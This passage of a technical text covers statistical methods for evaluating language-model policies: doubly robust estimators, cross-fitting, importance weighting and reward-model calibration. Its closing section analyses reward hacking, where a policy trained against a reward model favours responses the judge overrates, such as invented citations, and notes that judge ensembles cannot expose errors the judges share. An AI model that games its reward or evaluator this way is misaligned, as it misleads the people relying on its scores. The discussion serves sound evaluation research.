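The function $\mu$ is the ideal calibration curve, and $e$ is the probability that a response with inputs $S$ receives a label. Hats mark their estimates, so $\hat\mu$ is the fitted calibrator. The *augmented estimator* averages

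$$\hat\mu(S) + \frac{L}{\hat e(S)}\,\big(Y - \hat\mu(S)\big)$$

over all responses, labelled or not. An unlabelled response contributes only its calibrated score. A labelled one also contributes its residual, multiplied by $1/\hat e$ to stand in for similar responses without labels. If evaluators label one response in ten, each residual counts ten times.

The target is the value of $V$ that solves the *moment condition*

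$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mu(S) + \frac{L}{e(S)}\big(Y - \mu(S)\big) - V\Big] = 0.$$

Many moment conditions have the same solution. For example, $\mathbb{E}[\mu(S) - V] = 0$ also gives the right target when $\mu$ is exactly right. The conditions differ in how much an error in $\mu$ or $e$ shifts the solution.

### Why the bias is a product of two errors

Suppose evaluators fitted $\hat\mu$ and $\hat e$ on other data, so that both are fixed functions as far as the present responses are concerned. Suppose also that, among responses with the same $S$, having a label is unrelated to the outcome. The weighted residual then averages $(e/\hat e)(\mu - \hat\mu)$ at each value of $S$. Adding $\hat\mu$ and subtracting the correct answer $\mu$ leaves

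$$\hat\mu - \mu - \frac{e}{\hat e}\,(\hat\mu - \mu) = \Big(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\Big)(\hat\mu - \mu),$$

so the bias of the whole estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\Big)(\hat\mu - \mu)\Big].$$

The bias disappears if either function is right, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is the average product of their errors.

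Suppose the true value is 0.65 and the calibrator overstates every outcome by 10%. The true labelling probability is 0.10, but the evaluators believe it is 0.11.

| Method | Expected estimate | Error relative to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrator alone, $\hat\mu$ | 0.715 | +10% |
| Weighted labels alone, $LY/\hat e$ | 0.591 | −9.1% |
| Augmented estimator | 0.656 | +0.9% |

The bias is at most the root-mean-square size of $\hat\mu - \mu$ times that of $1 - e/\hat e$, so two errors of 10% leave a bias of at most about 1%. Errors that each average zero can still produce a bias if they tend to occur on the same responses.

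*Neyman orthogonality*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the general form of this property. In words, a small error in the nuisance functions has no first-order effect on the moment condition. To write it as a derivative, let $\eta = (\mu, e)$ be the true functions, $\tilde\eta = (\tilde\mu, \tilde e)$ any wrong ones, and $\psi$ the expression inside the moment condition. Moving a fraction $r$ of the way from the true functions to the wrong ones must satisfy

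$$\frac{d}{dr}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi\big(\eta + r(\tilde\eta - \eta)\big)\big]\Big|_{r=0} = 0.$$

For the augmented estimator, this follows from the bias formula. At distance $r$, the calibrator's error is $r(\tilde\mu - \mu)$ and the factor $1 - e/\hat e$ is approximately $r(\tilde e - e)/e$. Their product is proportional to $r^2$, so its slope is zero at $r = 0$. Halving both errors in the table would cut the bias from 0.0059 to about 0.0015. With the calibrator alone, the bias is $r\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde\mu - \mu]$, so halving the calibrator's error only halves the bias.

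*Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2021) applies the same idea to estimating one policy's value from another policy's records, with importance weights in place of $L/\hat e$. It shows that the augmented form is orthogonal but weighting alone is not.

Ahrens and colleagues measured how much orthogonality and data splitting each contribute. They simulated data on 9,915 households to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, changes net financial assets. The true effect in the simulation was about $6,889.

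| Method | Bias, same data | Bias, split data | Coverage of 95% intervals, same data | Coverage, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | $644 | $595 | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| Weighting alone | $747 | $756 | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Augmented estimator | $142 | $47 | 91.1% | 94.5% |

Splitting the data barely helped the two non-orthogonal methods. Their coverage figures are also higher than a real analyst could expect, because Ahrens and colleagues built the intervals from the estimates' true spread, which an analyst would not know.

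### How accurate the nuisance functions must be

An interval is valid only if the bias is small compared with the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. The usual *rate condition* is that both nuisance functions have errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so that the product of their errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

For example, suppose both errors shrink like $n^{-1/3}$. Increasing the sample from 400 to 40,000 divides the standard error by 10 but each nuisance error by only 4.6. The bias of the calibrator alone grows relative to the standard error, so the interval gets worse as data accumulate. The bias of the augmented estimator falls by a factor of 21.5 and eventually becomes negligible. One function may also converge more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$ if the other converges fast enough to compensate.

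It is often hard to know whether a method meets the condition. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method reaches the $n^{-1/4}$ rate for a function of many variables without some simplifying structure, and that many guarantees do not cover standard software with its default settings. They estimated how the pay for online jobs affects how long the jobs take to fill, using 258,352 job postings and 12 learning methods for the nuisance functions. The estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1, but the three methods that predicted held-out data best gave estimates between −0.06 and −0.04.

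### When evaluators know the labelling probabilities

Evaluators of language models can usually avoid this problem by choosing at random which responses to label. They then know $e$ exactly, so $1 - e/\hat e$ is zero for every response. The bias is therefore zero at any sample size and without a rate condition, even if the calibrator is inaccurate, as long as the calibrator was fitted on data independent of the labels that test it.

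A better calibrator still narrows the interval. Chen and colleagues explain that several versions of prediction-powered inference (PPI) differ only in how they approximate $\mu$. Basic PPI uses the score, tuned PPI uses a multiple of the score, and RePPI learns the whole curve $\mu$ with a flexible model. The more of the curve evaluators learn from the labels, the more they need to fit and test on separate labels.

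The labelling probabilities can differ between responses. Evaluators worried about overrated answers might label 20% of the responses that score above 0.8 and 2% of the rest. They would then weight each residual by 5 in the high-scoring group and by 50 in the other, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

The labelling probabilities used in the estimate must account for labels that never arrive. Suppose evaluators send 10% of responses to human raters, who skip half of the very long ones. For those responses, the assumed probability $\hat e$ is 0.10 but the true probability $e$ is 0.05, so $1 - e/\hat e$ is 0.5 and half of the calibrator's error on them remains in the estimate. If the raters skip responses for reasons related to quality that $S$ does not capture, the formula no longer applies.

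### Why random labelling does not excuse reuse

The bias formula treats $\hat\mu$ as fixed while the labels vary, which is false if those labels helped to fit it. To see the effect, write the calibrator as $\hat\mu = \mu + \Delta$ and suppose that labelling is uniformly random. Compared with using the ideal curve, basic PPI with this calibrator changes the estimate by

$$(\text{average } \Delta \text{ on unlabelled responses}) - (\text{average } \Delta \text{ on labelled responses}).$$

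If the calibrator was fitted on other data, the averages of $\Delta$ over the labelled and unlabelled responses have the same expectation, so their difference is zero on average. If the calibrator memorises its labels, $\Delta$ on each labelled response equals that response's noise, $Y - \mu$, and has no fixed relation to $\Delta$ on the unlabelled responses. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) identifies the labelled average as the source of the problem, since the unlabelled responses were not used in the fitting.

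Overfitting can cause harm even when it is hard to notice. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an estimate of a nuisance function that equals the truth plus a fraction $1/N^{1/2-\epsilon}$ of each observation's own noise, where $N$ is the sample size and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. With 10,000 observations and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this fraction is only 2.5%, and the estimated function converges to the truth almost as fast as any estimate can. But when they used it to estimate a regression coefficient on the same data, the bias grew without limit relative to the standard error as $N$ grew. Splitting the data, so that the function and the coefficient were estimated on different observations, removed this bias.

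### Cross-fitting step by step

The simplest split uses some labels to fit the calibrator and the rest to compute residuals, which leaves fewer labels for each task. *Cross-fitting* rotates the roles so that every label serves both purposes, but never for the same calibrator. With a random sample of $n$ labelled responses and $N$ unlabelled ones, the procedure is:

1. Divide the labelled responses at random into $K$ equal folds, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.
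2. For each fold $k$, fit a calibrator $\hat\mu^{(-k)}$ on the other $K - 1$ folds. This includes every step that uses labels, such as choosing features or fine-tuning a language model.
3. Apply each calibrator to the fold it did not use, and compute the residuals there.
4. Apply all $K$ calibrators to the unlabelled responses and average their predictions.
5. Add the mean residual from step 3 to the average prediction from step 4.

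With $I_k$ for the labelled responses in fold $k$ and $\tilde S_j$ for the inputs of unlabelled response $j$, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat\mu^{(-k)}(\tilde S_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in I_k}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu^{(-k)}(S_i)\big).$$

Zrnic and Candès call this method *cross-prediction*; others call it cross-prediction-powered inference. They prove that it is unbiased by showing that each calibrator has the same expected prediction for an unlabelled response as for a labelled response in its held-out fold, so the predictions cancel on average and leave $\mathbb{E}[Y]$.

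The method corrects the estimate in the opening example. With five folds, each fine-tuned reward model memorises 320 labels and returns the original scores for the other 80. Fine-tuning therefore does not improve the held-out scores, but their residuals again average −0.15, which reveals the distortion and brings the estimate back to 0.65.

### Choosing the folds

Responses to the same prompt belong in one fold because they are not independent. If a prompt is unusually hard, a calibrator can learn this from one response and use it to predict the outcome of a held-out one, which makes the held-out residuals too small. In the study of online jobs, Ahrens and colleagues put all of a recruiter's postings in the same fold for this reason. If an unlabelled response answers the same prompt as a labelled one, its prediction needs to come from the calibrator that was not fitted to that prompt.

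The standard error must also account for correlation between residuals on the same prompt. Suppose the 400 labels cover 100 prompts with four responses each, and residuals on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ times what the ordinary formula gives, so the 400 labels give as much information as 160 independent ones. The standard error in the running example rises from 0.020 to 0.032.

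*MEC* (2026), a paper on estimating averages from partly labelled data, gives 5 or 10 as the typical number of folds. Each calibrator uses half the labels with two folds and 90% with ten. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two. More folds require more fits, which matters if each fit involves fine-tuning a large model.

Zrnic and Candès compared cross-prediction with a single split that used half the labels for training. They simulated 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled observations and used ten folds. The table shows the standard deviation of the lower end of the 90% interval across repetitions.

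| Share of outcome variance that the inputs explain | Labels alone | Single split | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Cross-prediction was more stable than the single split in every case, but when the inputs explained half the variance, it barely improved on using the labels alone. A perfect calibrator would have reduced the figure to about 0.14. Most of that gain was lost because 90 labels were too few to learn the curve well. When the inputs explained none of the variance, the fitted calibrator only added noise.

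The estimate also depends on how the data are randomly divided into folds. Ahrens and colleagues used data on 656 American households to estimate the effect of a hospital stay on medical spending, with five different divisions. For one group of patients, the estimates ranged from $3,204 to $3,486, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with different divisions and reporting the median estimate. To calculate the variance, they add each repetition's estimated variance to the squared difference between its estimate and the median, then take the median of these sums.

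### Intervals that reflect the calibrator's uncertainty

A calibrator fitted on different labels would have given different predictions, and a valid interval must account for that variation. How much the variation matters depends on whether the estimate includes the mean residual.

Without the residual correction, any error in the calibration curve carries over into the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan found that when 5% of responses had labels, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance. An interval that treated the curve as exact would be about a third as wide as it should be and would contain the true value less than half the time. They instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and refits the curve each time. With the residual correction added, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. If the bootstrap is combined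 with cross-fitting, all copies of a resampled prompt must go in the same fold, or the curve will be tested on labels it was fitted to.

When the estimate includes the residual term and the residuals come from held-out folds (cross-fitting), an unusually high calibration curve raises the predictions and lowers the residuals by about the same amount. The earlier variance formula for basic PPI therefore still holds approximately in large samples, as if the calibrator had been known in advance.

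This approximation requires the calibrator to be stable, meaning that its predictions approach those of an average calibrator, up to a constant shift, as the number of labels grows. Zrnic and Candès define the average calibrator, which need not be accurate, as the average prediction of models trained on many independent sets of labels. To estimate the variance, they refit the model on 30 random subsets of the labels and compute residuals on the labels left out each time. They can't verify stability directly for complex models, but their intervals had approximately the intended coverage in simulations and in studies of forests, incomes and galaxies.

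### The policy must be fixed

Like the corrections in the previous section, cross-fitting requires the labelled and unlabelled responses to come from the same policy. It also assumes that this policy is fixed and that prompts are independent of one another. Narita and colleagues make a similar assumption about the policy that generated their records. If developers trained the policy against a reward model fitted on the same labels, the policy depends on those labels, and dividing them into folds afterwards does not remove that dependence.

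## Can labels collected from an earlier policy be used to judge a new one?

The corrections in the last two sections require labels on outputs from the policy being evaluated. Developers often have labels on an earlier policy's outputs instead and want to use them to judge the policy they have just trained. Researchers call this problem *off-policy evaluation*.

In medicine and advertising, trying out a new policy is often slow, costly or risky. Landesberg and Narayan point out that with language models, generating new responses is cheap and only labelling them is expensive. Evaluators therefore usually have true outcomes for old responses but just scores for new ones.

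### Three estimators

Let $\pi_0$ be the old policy, which produced $n$ labelled responses, and $\pi$ the new one. *Importance weighting* uses only the old responses and counts each one by its importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

A response that the new policy produces three times as often as the old one gets a weight of 3. The estimate is right on average because $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wY] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]$. This requires the exact probabilities under both policies and *overlap*, meaning that the old policy could have produced every response that the new one can. A common variant, self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes but adds a small bias.

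The *direct method* uses the old labels only to fit a calibrator $f$, then averages its scores over $N$ new responses:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j.$$

It needs no probabilities, but it assumes that $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y - f] = 0$, so that the distortion $B(\pi)$ is zero under the new policy.

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct estimate and adds the weighted residuals of the old responses:

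$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) sets out this version for language models. If every weight equals 1, it becomes basic prediction-powered inference (PPI) with old labels.

Suppose evaluators use estimated weights $\hat w$ and fit $f$ on separate data, as in cross-fitting. If $\mu$ is the average outcome for a given response, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is

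$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\hat w}{w}\Big)(f - \mu)\Big].$$

The bias disappears if either the weights or the calibrator is right, as with labelling probabilities in the previous section. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024) prove this for a closely related estimator in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*.

The earlier example of solid and padded answers shows the difference between the methods. The calibrator was perfect under the reference policy, but training then changed the mix of answers:

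| Kind of response | Share before | Share after | Weight | Calibrated score | Mean true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solid | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 5% | 45% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The trained policy's true value is 0.65. The direct method gives 0.80. PPI with the old labels also gives 0.80, because the mean residual on those labels is zero. Importance weighting gives 0.65. The doubly robust estimator also gives 0.65, because it gives the residual of −0.40 on each padded answer a weight of 9. If evaluators mistakenly use a weight of 6 for padded answers, importance weighting gives 0.575 and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.71.

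### Why the weights fail on long text

With a real language model, the weights can be very large or very small. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a whole response is the product of one ratio per token. Each ratio is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the earlier one. A 200-token response has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,300, if every ratio is 1.05, and about 0.000035 if every ratio is 0.95.

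Under the old policy, the weights always average 1. A few enormous weights must therefore come with a great many that are close to zero, and an estimate from a few hundred labels depends on which of the rare heavy responses happen to be among them. The *effective sample size* measures this concentration:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one response has nearly all the weight. In the example above it is 22% of $n$, so 400 labels give an effective sample size of about 87.

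In a large sample, $\mathrm{ESS}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]$. Since $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} \le e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

A policy that has moved 10 nats from the old one leaves at most one effective label per 22,000.

The loss grows quickly with length even if the policies differ little on each token. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with standard deviation $s$ under the old policy. For a response of $T$ tokens, the logarithm of the weight is then roughly normal with variance $Ts^2$, and $\mathrm{ESS}/n$ is about $e^{-Ts^2}$:

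| Tokens | $s = 0.05$ | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 61% | 14% |
| 200 | 61% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 14% | 0.03% | below 0.0001% |

*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with responses from older policies, also finds that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with response length. One popular remedy replaces the product of the token ratios with an average ratio per token. *VESPO* argues that this gives responses with the same token ratios the same weight even when their lengths differ. If every token has a ratio of 1.05, the true weight is about 130 for a 100-token response and about 17,300 for a 200-token response.

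Another remedy is to cap large ratios. This reduces the variance but adds bias, and the weights may still be unusable. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated a policy on the records of 500 patients and capped each treatment step's ratio at 20. The cap affected 47% of the ratios, but the effective sample size was still 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight.

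The doubly robust estimator has the same problem. When nearly all weights are close to zero, its correction term is usually close to zero too, so the estimate is close to the direct one. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled responses and little overlap, Xiang and colleagues found large errors for both importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator. Being unbiased helps little here, because the average over repeated samples depends on rare samples that contain a response with a very large weight.

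### What a healthy effective sample size can hide

A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one does not show that the old labels cover the new policy's behaviour. Suppose half of the new policy's responses are of a kind that the old policy produced once in 10,000. A sample of 400 old responses then has a 96% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none and the policies otherwise behave alike, every response in the sample has a weight of about 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 400, the maximum, even though the labels contain no information about half of the new policy's responses.

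Evaluators can detect the problem because the average weight is 0.5 instead of the expected value of about 1. Self-normalised weighting removes this sign by rescaling the weights to average 1.

### Thirteen estimators on Chatbot Arena

Landesberg and Narayan compared the three approaches on the five Arena policies described earlier: a base policy, a rerun of it, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger model and a deliberately unhelpful policy. They tested 13 estimators at five sample sizes, with five different shares of the responses labelled, from 5% to 100%, and repeated each combination 50 times. The table shows the main results, averaged over all combinations.

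| Method | Policy pairs ranked correctly | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores of new responses | 91% | 0% |
| Calibrated scores of new responses | 94% | about 95% |
| Self-normalised weighting | 38% | 98% |
| Weighting with smoothed weights | 47% | 99% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 79% | 99% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | 94% | 99% |

The raw scores ranked policies well but never gave a valid interval. Calibration slightly improved the ranking and greatly improved the intervals, as long as the intervals accounted for uncertainty in the calibrator. With 5,000 prompts per policy and 250 labels in total, calibrated scoring ranked 99% of pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

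The ranking figures are less impressive than they look, because four of the ten pairs among the five policies include the unhelpful policy. A method that always put that policy last and guessed on the other six pairs would score 70% on average. If calibrated scoring always put it last, it ranked about 91% of the other six pairs correctly. Both weighting methods scored below 50%, so they must often have failed to put the unhelpful policy last.

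The raw weights for the three policies that differed substantially from the base had effective sample sizes below 1%. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by replacing them with a low-variance combination of rising and falling functions of the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but the ranking remained close to chance.

Smoothing could not help much because it left the weights nearly equal. When weights average 1, a weighted average of the scores differs from the plain average by $\mathrm{Cov}(w, f)$, which is at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the scores. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22. If the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate must lie within 0.05 of the old policy's average, whatever the new policy is like. Smoothed weighting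 did have a small typical error, 0.025, on the policies other than the unhelpful one. That fits this explanation, because nearly identical estimates are fairly accurate when the policies are about equally good.

The weights were also inaccurate. The rerun had the same model and system prompt as the base policy, so all its weights should have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%, but the measured effective sample size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect rounding differences and inconsistent behaviour in the service that computed the probabilities. *PipelineRL* (2025) mentions a related problem in training, where differences between the software that generates text and the software that updates the model can make their policies differ. Many evaluators cannot compute weights at all, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let users of their chat models look up the probability of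 a given text.

The doubly robust estimator did no better than calibrated scoring alone, at 94.1% against 94.4%. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that unstable weights added noise without adding information. But the correction term in the formula given above compares scores with true outcomes, while theirs multiplies the weights by the difference between two calibrated scores for the same response, one from a calibrator fitted on all labels and one from a calibrator that left some out. Their term could not have revealed a distortion even with perfect weights, so the result is weak evidence against a doubly robust estimator that uses true residuals.

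### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure of weighting with a lower limit on its standard error. Take any set of responses that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the new policy's output and a share $\beta$ of the old policy's. Labels for one and the same response can vary, for example because raters disagree. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any fixed response in the set. Then

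$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat V_{\text{IW}}) \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}.$$

The full bound multiplies the right-hand side by a factor of at least 1, which grows as the weights within the set become more uneven.

The proof starts from the variance of $wY$. Label noise alone makes this variance at least $\sigma^2$ times the average of $w^2$ over old responses, counting those outside the set as zero. The average of $w$, computed the same way, is $\alpha$, so the average of $w^2$ is at least $\alpha^2/\beta$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing the variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives the bound.

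The expected number of labelled responses in the set is $\beta n$, so weighting can't be much more precise than averaging only the labels that are relevant to the new policy. Suppose 90% of the new policy's responses are of a kind that made up 1% of the old policy's. Then about 50 of 5,000 old labels are relevant. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the standard error is at least 0.025, about nine times the standard error that label noise alone would give an average over 5,000 labels from the new policy.

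To measure coverage, Landesberg and Narayan count a response as typical of the new policy if its average improbability per token is below the 90th percentile for that policy's own responses ($\alpha = 0.9$). They found that 80% of the base policy's responses were typical for the rerun, 49% for the changed system prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the larger model. They advise against relying on old responses when fewer than 70% are typical.

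These shares explain only a small part of the failure. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the last three give a coverage penalty $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ between 1.3 and 2.1, but the paper reports standard errors inflated by factors of 24 to 61. Most of the inflation must come from uneven weights among the typical responses, and measurement error may have caused some of that unevenness. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate poor coverage from inaccurate probabilities.

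Their simulation with exact weights isolates the effect of length. For moderate and large differences between the policies, coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400 tokens. The error of importance weighting rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the direct method's error stayed near 0.01.

The bound gives no limit when a response always receives the same outcome, as when a program passes or fails fixed tests, because $\sigma$ is then zero. The proof also assumes exact weights, so it does not cover smoothed weights, which reduce the variance but introduce bias.

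### Testing whether the calibration still holds

The direct method avoids weights but depends on a calibrator that an evaluator fitted to another policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan call its key assumption *mean transport*: the mean residual must still be zero under the new policy. To test it, they label a small random sample of the new policy's responses and compute

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(Y_i - f_i), \qquad t = \frac{\bar r}{s/\sqrt{m}},$$

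where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $m$ residuals. If $t$ is too far from zero, they recommend fitting a new calibrator for that policy or declining to report its absolute level.

The Arena results reported earlier came from this test. Three policies passed, and the unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31. All five policies had the same prompts, so the shift came entirely from the kinds of response the unhelpful policy gave.

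A pass is much less informative than a failure. With 100 labels and residuals that have a standard deviation of 0.40, a test at the usual 5% level detects a distortion of 0.05 only about a quarter of the time, so an evaluator who drops the correction after a pass would usually report a value that is 0.05 too high. Adding $\bar r$ to the average score regardless of the test result avoids this bias, because it is PPI with labels from the right policy. Landesberg and Narayan prefer a new calibrator after a failure because adding $\bar r$ corrects only the average, but the average is all that matters for a policy's overall value.

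They also ran the test on programming problems, where the true outcome was whether the code passed its unit tests. The base policy, GPT-4o, passed 87.4% of the time. GPT-4o mini judged the code, and the mean residual on its own programs was −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to self-preference and warn against letting a model judge itself without a check.

A weak judge would have produced the same result even without self-preference. On this task, Youden's index $J$ was 0.05, so the judge barely distinguished working code from broken code. A calibrator fitted to such a judge predicts roughly the base policy's pass rate for every policy. GPT-4o mini's pass rate was 80.9%, which is 6.5 points below the base policy's and matches the residual exactly. A deliberately buggy policy passed 56% of the time, 31 points below the base policy, but its calibrated score was only about 3 points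 lower, leaving a residual of −0.28.

Another of their experiments shows the same bias towards the old policy's average. Using pairs of Arena responses, they varied how often response A won in the calibration data, while A won about 51% of the test pairs. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when A won 30% of the calibration pairs, and 0.14 too high when A won 70%. The sensitivity–specificity correction was off by less than 0.007 throughout, because the judge's error rates stayed the same. Fiedler found that these rates often differ between models, and this affects comparisons between models most. Chen and colleagues, whose estimators are the most precise when nothing shifts between the calibration and test data, leave this problem to future work.

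The Arena results are also limited evidence about training. GPT-5, which supplied the true outcomes, is itself a model and received the same grading instructions as the judge, so the test cannot detect errors that the two share. More importantly, none of the five policies had been trained against the judge. A larger model or a new system prompt changes the responses for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes, whereas optimising against the judge's score favours responses that the judge overrates. The three passes therefore give little reason to expect that a policy trained against the judge would also pass.

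### Where reweighting works

Weights stay much smaller when the policy makes one choice from a short list. In *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation*, Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues (2024) studied how the city of Zurich could encourage immigrants to apply for citizenship. They sent people one of three letters at random, then used the responses to learn a rule for choosing each person's letter. If each letter has a probability of one third, a person who received the letter that the rule would choose has a weight of 3, and everyone else has a weight of 0. The effective sample size is then a third of the original sample for any such rule.

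Narita and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on online advertisements with about 55 possible designs. They used 40 million displays chosen by one algorithm to predict the click rate of another, then compared the prediction with the second algorithm's actual click rate, measured over the same period on other users. The relative error was 0.57 for the doubly robust estimator with cross-fitting, 0.65 to 0.67 for doubly robust versions without cross-fitting, and 0.73 for weighting alone.

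The number of successive choices matters as well as the number of options. Narita and colleagues also simulated a cart that must balance a pole by repeatedly moving left or right. Across six settings, the mean squared error was 101 to 301 for weighting, 20 to 28 for the direct method, and 5 to 11 for the cross-fitted doubly robust estimator, which combines the two. The combination can beat both methods even when the weights are very unstable, because the weights multiply the residuals, which are smaller than the outcomes if the outcome model is reasonably accurate. Without cross-fitting, one doubly robust version did worse than the direct method when the old policy rarely acted at random.

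Nam and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimator works like insurance. In a small simulation they deliberately misspecified either the outcome model or the weights:

| Mean squared error | Both correct | Outcome model wrong | Weights wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0.002 | 0.914 | 0.002 |
| Doubly robust | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The protection slightly reduced accuracy when the outcome model was right and prevented a very large error when it was wrong. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, the outcome model alone did reasonably well, and the two methods were about equally accurate.

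One way to get steadier weights for text is to compare the policies on something coarser than the exact words. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn of a conversation as a choice of a tool and a style. It capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Such an evaluation would not detect a change in how the model writes once it has chosen a tool and style.

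Xiang and colleagues instead represent each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They weight the labelled old responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. In the basic version, which puts no other restriction on the weights, the correction is found by taking the residual of the labelled response nearest to each new response and averaging these residuals. In their simulations and language-model tests, this method gave smaller errors than PPI, importance weighting or the usual doubly robust estimator. It relies on responses with similar embeddings having similar residuals, which may not hold when a real citation and an invented one look alike. If the old policy produced nothing like the new responses, even the nearest neighbour's residual is a poor estimate.

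For best-of-$n$, evaluators can compute the importance weights almost exactly, even for long responses. As shown earlier, a chosen response's quantile $u$ among the reference policy's scores for the same prompt has density $n u^{n-1}$. This density is also the importance weight, so no weight exceeds $n$. The effective share of the labels is $(2n-1)/n^2$, or 12% for best-of-16, so 400 labelled reference responses are about as informative as 48 labelled best-of-16 responses. Evaluators must score many reference responses to each prompt to find the quantiles, but they need no further labels. They can't compute the weights this way for reinforcement learning, because the trained policy's weights depend on every token, not just on the score.

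## Does splitting the data still work when the policy was trained against the score?

Cross-fitting comes too late if developers have already trained the policy against a reward model fitted on the same labels. An obvious remedy is to split the labels in half before training, fit a separate reward model on each half, train the policy against one, and judge it with the other.

Whether this works depends on how the policy came to depend on the data:

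| What the policy has adapted to | Does splitting the labels remove the bias? |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the labels that trained the reward model | Yes |
| Systematic errors that a second reward model would share | No |
| Evaluation data that developers checked repeatedly | No |

### What a second reward model can detect

In an earlier example, the reward model's error had a variance of 0.25, and training with penalty $\beta = 0.5$ produced a distortion of $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. Suppose 0.10 of this variance comes from label noise and 0.15 from errors that all reward models of the same type would share. If the two parts are independent, training raises the mean of each by its variance divided by $\beta$, so label noise contributes 0.2 to the distortion and shared error contributes 0.3.

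A second reward model, fitted on other labels, has its own noise. The policy has not adapted to that noise, so the noise averages zero, but the error that both models share still makes the second model's average score 0.3 too high. An evaluator who treats the second score as the truth would estimate the distortion at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Adding more reward models as judges does not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Disagreement between the judges measures only the errors they do not share. If every judge overrates invented citations, as the gold model did in an earlier example, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give if such citations improved a response. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a measure of quality from a source other than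 these judges.

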